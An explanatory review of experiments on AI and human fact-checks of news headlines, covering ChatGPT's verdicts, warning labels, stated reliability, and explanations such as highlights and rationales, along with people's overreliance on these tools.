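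One of the four headlines that ChatGPT wrongly judged false was about Digital World Acquisition Corp, which wanted to delay its merger with Donald Trump's media business. ChatGPT doubted that the company existed and said that Trump was not involved in any media company.

### Why discernment did not improve

People in the control group believed true headlines 39 percentage points more often than false ones. Among those who saw ChatGPT's answers, the gap was 4.5 points smaller. That drop was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so any benefit is likely to be small. The gap between sharing true and false headlines fell by only 0.4 points.

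The table below breaks the 4.5-point result down by verdict. The changes in belief come from the researchers' regression analysis, which adjusts for age and education. The last column is each change multiplied by the share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines it applies to, with the sign reversed for false headlines because believing them lowers discernment.

| Headline and verdict | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
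|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, judged false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| False, judged false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |

ChatGPT's verdicts had the clearest effect on true headlines that it judged false. People believed these headlines 12 points less often (12.75 in the unadjusted data), which is clear overreliance. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by about 9 or 10 points.

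Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that belief in the 18 false headlines did not fall when ChatGPT correctly told people they were false, which was the tool's best work. The small rise in the table was not significant in the unadjusted data, so DeVerna and colleagues left it out of their main results. It is safer to read it as no effect than as a backfire. Perhaps most people already doubted that Trump was suing the Founding Fathers, and those who said they believed it had reasons that a paragraph from ChatGPT couldn't change. Readers had much less reason to reject a wrong verdict on a real but obscure story about a merger.

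The remaining room for improvement was on the true headlines, and people do tend to doubt true news. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled many experiments in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that this bias was stronger when headlines came with a picture and an opening sentence, as many of these did. A tool that confirmed true stories could have helped a good deal, but ChatGPT confirmed only three.

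The fact checks written by people confirmed all 20 true headlines. They raised discernment in belief by 18 points and roughly doubled discernment in sharing, which rose by 9 points. Nearly all of the improvement in belief came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while belief in false headlines barely changed.

This result does not show that people trust human checkers more than AI, because participants in this condition knew only that they would see "fact-checking information", not who had written it. The checks were also always correct, opened with a blunt "The above claim is True" or "The above claim is False", and often described the publisher as trustworthy or as a satire site. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The researchers also added this condition at the request of reviewers and collected its data in 2024, a year after the rest,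 so participants were not randomly assigned to see a human check or ChatGPT's.

### What "unsure" did

The finding that unsure answers made people believe false headlines more is worrying, but it is based on only two headlines. One claimed that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members, and the other claimed that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican.

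ChatGPT began its reply to the Taco Bell headline by saying that someone with racist views might well want what the headline described. That is closer to an argument for the headline than an admission of ignorance, and it may have been what raised belief. For the 13 true headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, belief rose by only about 1 point.

Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT labeled "unsure", 13 were true, so a reader who knew this record would have taken the label as a sign that a headline was true. Participants had no way to know this, and the ratio came from the choice of headlines, so it could easily be reversed with a different set.

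Requiring the model to answer only "true" or "false" would not have solved the problem. In 2024 DeVerna and colleagues tested this on the same headlines with a later version of GPT-3.5. It classified 25 of the 40 correctly but labeled 13 of the 20 true headlines false. Since wrong "false" verdicts did the most damage to belief in the main experiment, this version might well have done more harm than the original.

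### Choosing whether to look

In the optional condition, each headline came with the question "Would you like ChatGPT to help you verify the headline?" People in the belief group opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 answers, but across the optional groups, about half the participants opened nearly all of them and the other half opened only a handful.

When ChatGPT correctly judged a headline false, people who opened its answer were 29 points *more* likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. In the sharing group, people who opened the answer were 29 to 39 points more willing to share, regardless of the headline or the verdict.

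Most of the 29-point gap probably reflects who chose to look at the answers rather than harm from seeing them. Most participants opened either nearly all the answers or very few, so the comparison is largely between two different sorts of people. The forced condition, which randomized who saw the answers, gives a much better estimate of the average effect of seeing a correct "false" verdict, and that effect was close to zero.

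DeVerna told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that people may be ignoring accurate information after choosing to view it. It is also possible that the answers slightly reduced these people's belief from an even higher starting point.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to answer "Yes" whatever the question. The participants answered "Yes" or "No" both to the offer of help and to the question about the headline, so a habit of agreeing would link the two answers. The experiment's attention check may have strengthened this effect. It told people to answer "Yes" to a headline claiming that the sky is yellow, so someone who answered "Yes" to everything would have passed. The researchers excluded everyone who didn't answer "Yes", which was more than half of those tested in every group with a recorded figure. A habit of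 agreeing can't fully explain the results, because people who looked at ChatGPT's answers were 17 points *less* likely to believe true headlines that it had judged false. This suggests that at least some of them were reading the answers.

Participants were randomly assigned to either a control group or a group with an optional ChatGPT check beside these headlines, so the effect of offering the check is much easier to interpret. On average, offering it made no detectable difference to discernment, which changed by −0.3 points for belief and −0.7 for sharing compared with the control group.

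### Newer models

These results come from an early 2023 model that is no longer available. DeVerna told Dolan that the model was "now outdated" and that participants saw only a single response. Newer chatbots can search the web for recent news, but *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that even with reasoning and web search, they are not reliable unless they are given selected evidence.

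The closest experiment with a recent model, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), gave a more encouraging result. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT 5.1 with live web search. It opened its first reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and normally cited at least three sources. One version was restricted to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, but the slant mattered little.

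Both versions correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. In the older experiment, ChatGPT correctly judged 15% of true headlines. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points in the first of two studies and 1.09 in the second when the chatbot correctly judged it true, and fell by 0.78 and 0.85 when the chatbot correctly judged it false. The averages from the first study imply that, even at the lowest accuracy recorded, the gap in trust between true and false headlines grew by more than a point.

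He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference from the earlier result: their chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and their participants had a live conversation instead of reading a screenshot. The first probably matters most, because the old ChatGPT could confirm so few true headlines. But it doesn't explain why correct "false" verdicts lowered trust in this study and had no effect in the earlier one. The clear label and cited sources may be part of the reason, as may the use of real misinformation instead of so much satire.

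Part of the effect could also come from rating the headlines twice, which no group did without a chatbot. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points in the group with an AI bot, but also by 0.1 points in the control group.

Other recent work points the same way, though it tests slightly different things. Participants in a small MIT Media Lab study were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while a chatbot was helping them. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), on the LSE USAPP blog, describes an experiment with 1,450 Republicans that looked at engagement with misinformation. Reducing that engagement is welcome, but a check that made people wary of every post would also reduce it.

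The finding about unsure answers has not held up well. In the experiments by He and colleagues, an "Unverifiable" verdict *lowered* trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points. For true headlines, trust fell by 0.63 in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second, and not all of these changes were significant. DeVerna and colleagues had themselves cited earlier research in which people took uncertain fact checks to mean "false". An "Unverifiable" label given after a web search also differs from a paragraph that begins by explaining how the claim could be true. The effect of an unsure verdict seems to depend heavily on its wording.

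Wrong verdicts, by contrast, still do harm with the newer model. When the newer chatbot judged a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, slightly more than when it judged a false headline false. The difference may be because people trusted true headlines more to begin with, but there is no sign that they recognized the verdicts as wrong. They were misled less when the chatbot judged a false headline true. Trust rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points, less than half the rise for true headlines judged true, even though trust in false headlines started lower and had more room to rise. Both kinds of mistake moved trust in the wrong direction, even though people could inspect the chatbot's sources, open a panel showing its searches and ask as many questions as they liked.

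## AI and human warning labels on social media posts

A warning label under a social media post gives users much less information than a chatbot's reply. It may be a single line stating that an AI system or a fact-checker has disputed the claim. Users who can't judge the claim themselves, and don't know how accurate that particular system or fact-checker is, must rely on what they believe about AI systems or fact-checkers in general.

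*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from AI and human checkers without varying how accurate the checkers were. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) attributed every label to an AI and told people that the AI was either reliable or unreliable.

### Six versions of a label

Liao and colleagues showed 291 US adults six headlines as posts in FactDeck, a simulated social media app built for the study. The checker was either an AI system or a human, and there were three kinds of label. Evidence-based labels referred to information that contradicted the post, feature-based labels pointed to suspicious wording or odd phrasing, and "black box" labels gave no reason. About 48 people saw each of the six combinations of checker and label.

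Penn State, whose researchers led the study, reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that people trusted the AI and human checkers about equally. Neither that account nor the paper's abstract gives average scores or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how close the two levels of trust were. If about 145 people saw each kind of checker, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ±0.23 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a small difference in trust.

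### Two stereotypes about machines

The researchers explain the result with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a machine's output by their stereotypes of machines. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *AI expert shares how to build a sharper mind* (2026), S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, compared it to believing medical advice because the speaker wears a white lab coat. He said people with too much information to check will trust a machine because they think of machines as objective, accurate and unbiased.

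*Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure the shortcut, found that the stereotypes associated with it are both positive, such as "expert" and "fair", and negative, such as "rigid" and "superfluous". Liao and colleagues therefore distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person, from a negative one, the belief that it lacks human judgement. A person can hold both beliefs about the same warning label.

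An invented example shows how the two can cancel. Suppose that replacing a human checker with an AI raises people's belief in the checker's objectivity by 1 point on a seven-point scale, and that each point adds 0.4 to their trust. Suppose it also raises their belief that the checker lacks judgement, and that each point of this subtracts 0.4. If the second belief rises by 0.5 points when the label cites suspicious wording and by 1.5 points when it cites evidence, then switching to an AI raises trust by 0.2 points in the first case and lowers it by 0.2 points in the second.

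| Reason on the label | Through "objective" | Through "lacks judgement" | Total effect of using an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Contradicting evidence | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

People would trust the AI more with one kind of check and less with the other, so looking only at the average would make it seem that they don't care who checked the post.

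Broadly, both the positive and the negative belief about machines predicted trust. Users understood evidence-based labels better than feature-based ones, but the evidence-based labels were also more likely to bring to mind the negative belief, which concerns what machines are bad at. According to Penn State, participants tended to trust AI more for spotting red flags in posts, and humans more for piecing evidence together.

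The researchers measured the two beliefs but did not experimentally change them, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who already trusts a label for another reason, such as agreeing with it, may be more willing to call the algorithm behind it objective.

These stereotypes also probably do not lead people to trust AI with the right tasks. Sundar told Penn State that AI can be much better than humans at sifting evidence from multiple sources, "despite what people think". Suspicious wording is a weak reason to call a claim false, since anyone can write a false claim in sober prose and many true headlines are sensational. If Sundar is right, participants gave the AI the most credit for the less dependable method. Presentation also easily weakens these stereotypes. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that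 a more conversational chatbot makes people less likely to think of a machine's limits, even when its information is wrong.

### Why other comparisons disagree

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes earlier evidence as mixed on whether people respond better to AI or human checkers. In 2019, Seo, Xiong and Lee found that people trusted warnings from fact-checkers more than warnings from machines. In 2020, Yaqub and colleagues found that labels from fact-checkers did more to stop people sharing false stories than labels from AI, news media or the public.

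*AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments in the US and the UK in which AI checks generally reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation.

Liao told Penn State that beliefs that cancel each other out could explain such inconsistent results. Audiences would favour the AI if they think mostly about objectivity, and the human if they think mostly about judgement. Some evidence suggests that audiences differ in this way. In a study of content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines, and political ideology also helped predict which stereotype people applied.

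But an explanation is hard to disprove if it fits a preference for AI, a preference for humans and no preference at all. Researchers can test it by predicting in advance who will prefer which checker. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?* (2026) comes close to such a test. In its experiment with 526 people, fact checks attributed to AI were no more effective than those attributed to a human, even among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic, for whom the AI label should have helped most.

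In the same experiment, telling people how the check was done narrowed the partisan gap in how credible they thought the checker was. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) reports that knowing about AI's role made fact checks seem less politically biased to Republicans in some cases. This is compatible with the finding that conservatives responded about equally to AI and human checks, because a person can think a check is fair and still not change their mind about the headline.

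It could be useful for readers to see a fact-checker as objective but flawed. The University of Florida's summary of a 2025 paper by Moon and Kahlor suggests that this perception may prompt readers to question a story instead of asking whether it feels right for someone on their side. Whether they then reach the right answer depends on what else they know.

### Telling people how reliable the AI is

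Seo and colleagues replaced some of this guesswork with a direct statement about accuracy. They ran three online experiments with a total of 2,692 US crowdworkers. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 COVID-19 headlines, half of them false, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). Participants then rated four statements about the AI, such as "The AI warning is helpful when I make judgments about news veracity", and the average of these four ratings was their trust score.

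Every false headline had a label saying that an AI system disputed it, and no true headline did. There was no real AI system. The researchers took the false headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact and added the labels themselves, so the labels were always right.

In the third experiment, 968 people judged 12 headlines after reading that this invented AI system would be "pretty reliable", and another 12 after reading that it "could be pretty unreliable, so it probably will make a lot of mistakes". Some people read the good description first and others read the bad one first. The labels were equally accurate in both halves, so only the stated reliability changed.

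The table gives average ratings from the second and third experiments. The "Gap" column shows discernment, calculated here from the averages.

| Group | True headlines | False headlines | Gap | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, label only | 5.48 | 3.17 | 2.31 | 5.49 |
| Experiment 2, label and blue "credible" bars | 5.41 | 3.22 | 2.19 | 4.98 |
| Experiment 2, label and red "false" bars | 5.33 | 2.89 | 2.44 | 5.18 |
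| Experiment 3, AI described as unreliable | 5.35 | 2.16 | 3.19 | 4.52 |
| Experiment 3, AI described as reliable | 5.68 | 2.14 | 3.54 | 5.21 |

Trust was 0.69 points higher when people read that the AI was reliable, which is a large effect for two sentences of text. The paper's results clearly show this difference, although its introduction states that trust did not depend on reliability. Some of the difference may have arisen because the same people saw both descriptions and then answered questions about trust, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. Even so, trust in the system described as unreliable was above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

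The description also increased discernment by about 0.35 points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, which had no labels. When an AI labels false posts, people can also draw conclusions from the lack of a label. If they think the AI catches most false stories, they can assume an unlabelled one is probably true, but if they think it makes many mistakes, an unlabelled story might be one it missed.

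In the third experiment, belief in the false headlines was 2.16 with one description and 2.14 with the other. Ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall, though in the group that saw only labels they did fall slightly when the AI was described as reliable. Belief in false headlines had been higher in the first two experiments, averaging 3.65 and 3.09. The third took place in 2022, when people had had longer to hear that these stories from late 2021 were false. It also used a screening service to keep out careless crowdworkers, and only 4% of its participants called themselves competent or expert in AI, compared with 37% in the first experiment.

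Discernment improved because the reassuring description happened to be true. If the AI had missed half the false headlines, the same description would probably have made people more likely to believe the ones it missed. The false warning that the AI was unreliable caused underreliance by making people trust a perfect set of labels less. People's trust followed what they were told about the AI's reliability. Its actual reliability never changed, so the experiment can't show whether that would have affected trust.

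The study also cannot show whether people would have rejected a wrong label, since they never saw one. Without a group that saw no labels, it is impossible to say how much the labels themselves reduced belief. Participants also had other clues, because each false headline came with two invented user comments calling it false, while the comments on true headlines were neutral.

Participants in Liao and colleagues' experiment had no information about the AI or human checker's record, and their trust in a label depended partly on stereotypes. In Seo and colleagues' work, a short statement about the AI's record changed participants' trust considerably. Neither project tested the type of checker and its record together, so it is unclear whether people told that an AI and a human were equally accurate would still care which one had checked the post.

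### What the bar charts added

In all three experiments, some participants also saw an explanation under each label. It was a chart with three bars scoring the post's content, source and user comments from 1 to 5. In one version, the bars were blue and a longer bar meant "more credible". In another, they were red and a longer bar meant "more false".

The first experiment tested only the blue version. Headlines received lower average ratings with the charts (4.47) than with the label alone (4.67), but the drop was statistically significant only for true headlines. Seo and colleagues suspected that blue bars measuring credibility were a confusing way to explain why a post was false, so they added the red version in the second experiment.

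The charts with red bars reduced belief in false headlines from 3.17 to 2.89. They also reduced belief in true headlines by about half as much, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. Seo and colleagues take the drop for false headlines as evidence that the negative framing helped people detect misinformation, but the charts may have made people more sceptical of all headlines. In the third experiment the charts had no significant overall effect on ratings, so the advantage of the red version is supported by only one result.

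The researchers' choice of scores makes this result stranger. Every chart had two low scores and one high one: 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 2 and 5. On the blue charts, this meant that the post had little credibility in two respects, which agreed with the label. The red charts used the same sets of numbers, so two of the three bars marked the post as *less* false. Read literally, the red charts supported the label poorly, yet they were the ones that reduced belief.

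People may have responded more to the colour and the word "false" than to the scores, but they did not ignore the scores completely. With the red charts, the average rating was 2.72 when the longest bar was for content and 3.10 when it was for user comments. The charts could not have helped anyone check the AI's reasoning, because the researchers had assigned the scores arbitrarily.

Trust in the AI was lower with the charts in every experiment, by 0.28 to 0.51 points. Seo and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plain label because it looked familiar, much like Facebook's. A simpler explanation is that the charts weren't good. A user might see the AI give Twitter a source score of 1 under one post and 5 under another, and reasonably conclude that the AI was unreliable. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have had doubts like these. If so, the fall in trust was a sensible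 response to a poor explanation, even though the labels were right.

Exclusions may also have made the groups differ. People who saw the charts had to answer three extra comprehension questions, and the researchers removed anyone who failed. In the first experiment this left 297 people in the chart group and 413 in the label-only group, and the chart groups were smaller in the other experiments too. The people who remained in the chart groups may have been more attentive or more critical than average. The comparison between the two descriptions of reliability does not have this problem, because the same people saw both.

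Penn State's account of Liao and colleagues' study reports that users preferred some explanation to none. This seems to conflict with the lower trust in the charts, but a sentence that points to contradicting information is a much better explanation than three made-up scores. People can also like having an explanation and still trust the system less after reading it.

### What a few posts can reveal

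Participants in both projects saw at most 12 labels and never learned whether any label was correct, so they had little basis for judging the checker's accuracy themselves.

Suppose a user knows that a tool labels posts correctly either 90% or 70% of the time and wants to find out which. If the user learns the truth about each post afterwards, a few posts are quite informative. The better tool would get six in a row right 53% of the time, and the worse one 12% of the time. A user who initially thought both equally likely could therefore be about 82% sure of having the better tool after six correct labels in a row, and about 95% sure after 12.

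Without feedback, the user can only see how often the tool agrees with their own opinion. Say the user is right 65% of the time, and that whether the user is right on a post has nothing to do with whether the tool is. The two will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- with the 90% tool, 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 62% of the time
- with the 70% tool, 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 56% of the time

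A 20-point difference in reliability produces only a 6-point difference in how often the tools agree with the user. Over 12 posts, the better tool would agree 7.4 times on average and the worse one 6.7 times, too small a difference to notice. By the usual statistical standards, a user would need about 30 posts with feedback, or about 500 without, to tell the two tools apart.

People seem to use agreement to judge whether to trust an adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that, in an experiment without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often advisers agreed with them, not on how often the advisers were right. Changes in people's confidence after hearing the advice did reflect the advisers' accuracy, so people had picked up some information that didn't show in their trust ratings. Agreement still affected people when they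 got feedback.

This could be a particular problem with political news. Two of the true stories in Seo and colleagues' experiments came from CNN, which some Americans regard as a source of fake news. The researchers suspect that these people thought the AI had missed false stories when it left the CNN ones unlabelled, and so trusted it less. Such users would trust a less accurate tool more if it labelled CNN's stories as false.

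Seo and colleagues did not test how people learn about reliability through experience, and they leave this question to future research. People would see more examples with longer use but might not get more feedback, since someone who scrolls past a labelled post may never find out whether the label was right. A published accuracy record could help, and the large effect of a short description suggests that people would take it into account. But participants took the inaccurate description into account just as much, so the record would need to come from someone other than a platform with a reason to exaggerate.

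## Highlights and written rationales tested on crowdworkers and journalists

The bar charts in Seo and colleagues' experiments contained arbitrary scores, so the experiments could not show how people respond to a good explanation. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested better explanations in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They gave crowdworkers and journalists a fact-checking dashboard that showed a verdict alone, with highlights or with a written rationale. Both kinds of explanation raised trust in the tool, but it is much less clear that they improved anyone's judgement.

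### A simulated tool with planned mistakes

The dashboard showed a news story with its topic, source and date, next to a truthfulness rating from 0 to 100%. The researchers had simulated the rating, though it seemed to come from an AI system.

One group saw only this. Another also saw yellow highlights on statements worth checking, cyan highlights on emotional language, and a label rating the text as easy, medium or hard to read. The remaining group saw a short rationale instead of the highlights and label. The researchers marked the highlights by hand and drew the rationales from human work such as Snopes's fact checks. They describe these rationales as an idealised version of what a future tool might write. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to well-written explanations, and did not test whether explanations can reveal how a real model reached its verdict.

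Participants judged each of eight stories about the environment, crime and gender before and after seeing the tool's rating. The tool rated six stories correctly, but labelled one true story fake and one fake story true. The researchers planned these two mistakes and used clear-cut stories for them to make the mistakes easier to notice.

Of the 600 participants, 167 failed the check questions, leaving 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to reanalyse the same experiment. It reports a total of 406 people, including the journalists, but its demographic figures describe 433, and several of its test statistics exactly match those in the earlier paper. The two papers are best treated as one study, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

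Both papers present explanations partly as a legal duty, and the 2025 paper calls automated fact-checking a high-risk application under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) does not include fact-checking, so a tool would normally count as high-risk only if its makers intended it for a listed use, such as influencing how people vote.

### Who became more accurate

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the tool |
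|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 (5.8 stories of 8) | 0.82 (6.6 of 8) |
| Journalists | 0.88 (7.0 of 8) | 0.89 (7.1 of 8) |
| Tool | 0.75 (6 of 8) | |

These figures combine all three versions of the dashboard. Crowdworkers using the tool did better than either they or the tool did alone. This is uncommon, since in many experiments people with an AI adviser do worse than the adviser alone.

Crowdworkers could do better than the tool only by overruling it when it was wrong. The choice of stories probably made this easier, because the tool was wrong about two stories that the researchers had picked for being clear-cut. A real tool is more likely to fail on obscure or ambiguous claims, where users need the most help. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, for example, people struggled with the same cases as the model.

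Some of the improvement may also have come from judging each story twice, which no group did without the tool.

The tool had little to offer these journalists on these stories, because they already got seven out of eight right and the tool was less accurate than they were. A journalist who knew both accuracy rates but could not tell when the tool was right would have done best to ignore it. Their result therefore does not show that explanations are useless to experts in general.

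Schmitt and colleagues conclude that rationales brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the journalists' lead was not statistically significant with rationales (p = 0.32). It was significant with highlights (p = 0.02) and fell just short with the verdict alone (p = 0.06). But only 8 to 10 journalists used each version, according to the paper's text (an appendix gives slightly different numbers), so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance. By the same reasoning, crowdworkers who saw no explanation would also have caught up, since the gap with the verdict alone was not significant either.

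Neither paper reports a direct test of whether crowdworkers who saw rationales were more accurate than those who saw only the verdict. Schmitt and colleagues are more cautious in their 2025 paper, concluding that explanations do not consistently improve performance. Their chart shows higher median accuracy with rationales for both crowdworkers and journalists, but also a wider spread of individual scores. They suggest that rationales left more room for personal interpretation. If so, a rationale may help some users and mislead others, which the average would not show.

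### What the trust scores measured

Crowdworkers reported more trust in the tool when it showed highlights or rationales than when it showed only a verdict. Journalists' ratings rose too, though the increase was significant only in the longer questionnaire at the end. The difference between highlights and rationales was not significant.

The papers do not report average trust scores for each version, but the test statistics allow a rough estimate of the effect size. About 60% of the time, a randomly chosen crowdworker who saw highlights would have a higher trust score than one who saw only verdicts, counting ties as half. For rationales, the figure is about 65%. These differences are modest, since the figure would be 50% if there were no effect.

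Part of the increase may come from the questions. After each story, participants rated two statements, "The AI-system classified the news items correctly" and "I understand what the AI-system does", and the average was their trust score. An explanation could easily raise agreement with the second statement without making anyone more willing to depend on the tool. The final questionnaire has the same problem, since 6 of its 16 trust questions are about understanding the system or being satisfied with its explanations.

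The first statement could have provided a good test of calibration. Participants responded to it after every story, so the researchers could have checked whether agreement dropped for the two stories the tool got wrong, and whether it dropped further with explanations. Neither paper reports this comparison.

Crowdworkers also seem to have been generous raters. The verdict-only group had to rate the usefulness of explanations they hadn't seen, and still gave higher ratings than the journalists did. The crowdworkers' written comments may be more informative than their ratings. About 20% of the verdict-only group asked for more detail on how the AI had reached its rating, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw rationales. So the explanations met a demand, though many participants also wanted to know more about the sources.

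### Testing the claim of blind trust

The 2024 paper warns that explanations can lead crowdworkers to trust the tool blindly when it is wrong. To measure this, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the tool's rating:

**AI preference** = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (tool's rating − first rating)

Someone who first rates a story 20% truthful, then changes their answer to 50% after seeing the tool's rating of 80%, has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. A person who gave the same rating as the tool from the start and kept it also scores 1, so the measure counts coincidental agreement as following the tool.

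Both crowdworkers and journalists followed the tool less closely when it was wrong, so they did not trust it blindly. In both groups, AI preference was significantly lower for the two wrongly rated stories than for every other kind of story. The difference was medium to large, at 0.65 to 1.05 standard deviations for crowdworkers and 0.92 to 1.26 for journalists.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Crowdworkers using the tool judged an average of 6.6 out of 8 stories correctly, and the tool itself was right on six of the eight. Even if the crowdworkers got all six of those right, they must have been right about 28% of the time on the two stories that the tool got wrong. If they made any mistakes on the six, the figure must be higher. For journalists the minimum is 56%.

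However, both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate on the two wrongly rated stories after seeing the tool's ratings. They relied on the tool too much, though not blindly. The 0.09 rise in crowdworkers' accuracy must therefore combine a larger gain on the six stories the tool rated correctly with a loss on the other two. A tool that made more mistakes could have reduced their overall accuracy.

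The measure also understates how much a wrong rating can matter. A person who moves from 85 to the tool's rating of 90 scores 1, although the change is trivial. A person who starts at 10 and moves to 40 because the tool's rating is 85 scores only 0.4, despite going from near certainty that a story is fake to considerable doubt.

Explanations may have caused the overreliance, but the reported tests don't show that they did. The tests on the wrongly rated stories pool all three versions of the dashboard, so they include people who saw no explanation. The 2024 paper nevertheless states that the version with rationales led to overreliance. It doesn't describe what the rationales said when the tool was wrong. A rationale taken from a human fact check would contradict a wrong rating, while one written to support the rating, as a language model's probably would be, could make the mistake more convincing.

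Two stories are also too few to support general conclusions about mistakes. The stories were clear-cut, so people probably resisted bad advice more than they would on a harder claim, and the experiment may have underestimated overreliance.

Journalists followed the wrong ratings less than crowdworkers did, and Schmitt and colleagues suggest that media literacy can protect people from overreliance. Their evidence is weak. They state that the journalists had significantly higher media literacy, but their table shows an average of 5.67 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. People also rated their own skills, so the scores may reflect confidence rather than ability. Among crowdworkers working alone, those with high scores were no more accurate than those with low scores. Among journalists, higher scores went with better answers on the wrongly rated stories, but splitting 27 people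 into three literacy levels leaves few in each.

This questionnaire did not measure what made the journalists better. They may have known more about the stories or been more used to checking them.

### Earlier evidence on explanations

*Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) already showed overreliance on fact-checking tools. It tested a system that searched for articles about a claim, then estimated whether each headline supported the claim and how reputable its source was. The system used these estimates to calculate how likely the claim was to be true. Users could correct any estimate with a slider and watch the prediction change.

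In one randomised experiment, people judged claims such as "There is a case of Ebola in Kansas City" with or without the system's predictions. Correct predictions made people more accurate, and wrong ones often made them less accurate. Schmitt and colleagues later found the same pattern.

Another experiment compared the sliders with a fixed display. People who could change the estimates often improved their own answers when the system was wrong, though the sliders helped less when it was right. This is more encouraging than the results for highlights or rationales, because it suggests that users were finding particular errors instead of becoming more or less trusting overall. The sliders also accurately showed part of how the system worked, since its prediction depended on the estimates users were changing. But the experiments used only five test claims, plus one to check attention, so it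 is hard to say how often ordinary users would find such errors.

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, compared more kinds of explanation and found less. Their 180 American crowdworkers each rated 12 political headlines, half of them true, beside a verdict from an automated fact-checker. A control group of 30 saw only the verdict. Five other groups of 30 each saw a different explanation:

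- three displays of how much each word in the headline had influenced the verdict, modelled on techniques called LIME, SHAP and attention
- a set of social media comments about the story
- a set of excerpts from other news articles

Only the SHAP display raised agreement with the fact-checker significantly above the control group's, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 4. None of the explanations changed how willing people were to share the headlines.

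The three word displays were mock-ups that used the same invented scores. LIME and SHAP used colour to show whether a word pushed the verdict towards true or false, while the attention display used a single shade to show only how much the word mattered. Agreement was 0.28 points lower with the attention display than with SHAP. So how a tool draws its highlights can affect how persuasive they are, even when the scores are the same.

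Answers also varied less among people who saw LIME or SHAP than in the control group. Lim and Perrault take this as a sign that people were relying on the explanations. It could also be partly a ceiling effect, because answers close to the top of a four-point scale have less room to differ.

The experiment cannot show whether any of these explanations improved calibration, because Lim and Perrault do not report testing any wrong verdicts. They scored agreement by comparing people's ratings with the truth, so higher agreement always counted as better. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) cite another experiment with laypeople that did include wrong predictions. Explanations did not change people's overall views of the news stories, but they did increase overreliance when the AI was wrong.

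Some of Lim and Perrault's participants also objected that if highlights reveal which words make a post look false, people who spread misinformation can learn to avoid those words. This is a stronger argument against word highlights than against showing evidence, since rewording a false claim does not change the evidence against it.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

The crowdworkers in these experiments needed an answer about a story, but professional fact-checkers also have to defend their answer to an editor and then to the public, so they need a different kind of explanation. In June and July 2024, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what they would need from an AI tool. The interviewees' needs varied with the stage of their work.

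| Stage | Typical uses of AI | What the tool should show |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitoring social media and live debates | The keywords it searched for and why it picked a claim |
| Gathering evidence | Searching long documents, locating photographs, spotting bots | Search terms, sources checked, and why each source is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | Detecting manipulated images, audio and video | The specific evidence used, the steps of reasoning and the reasons for any uncertainty |
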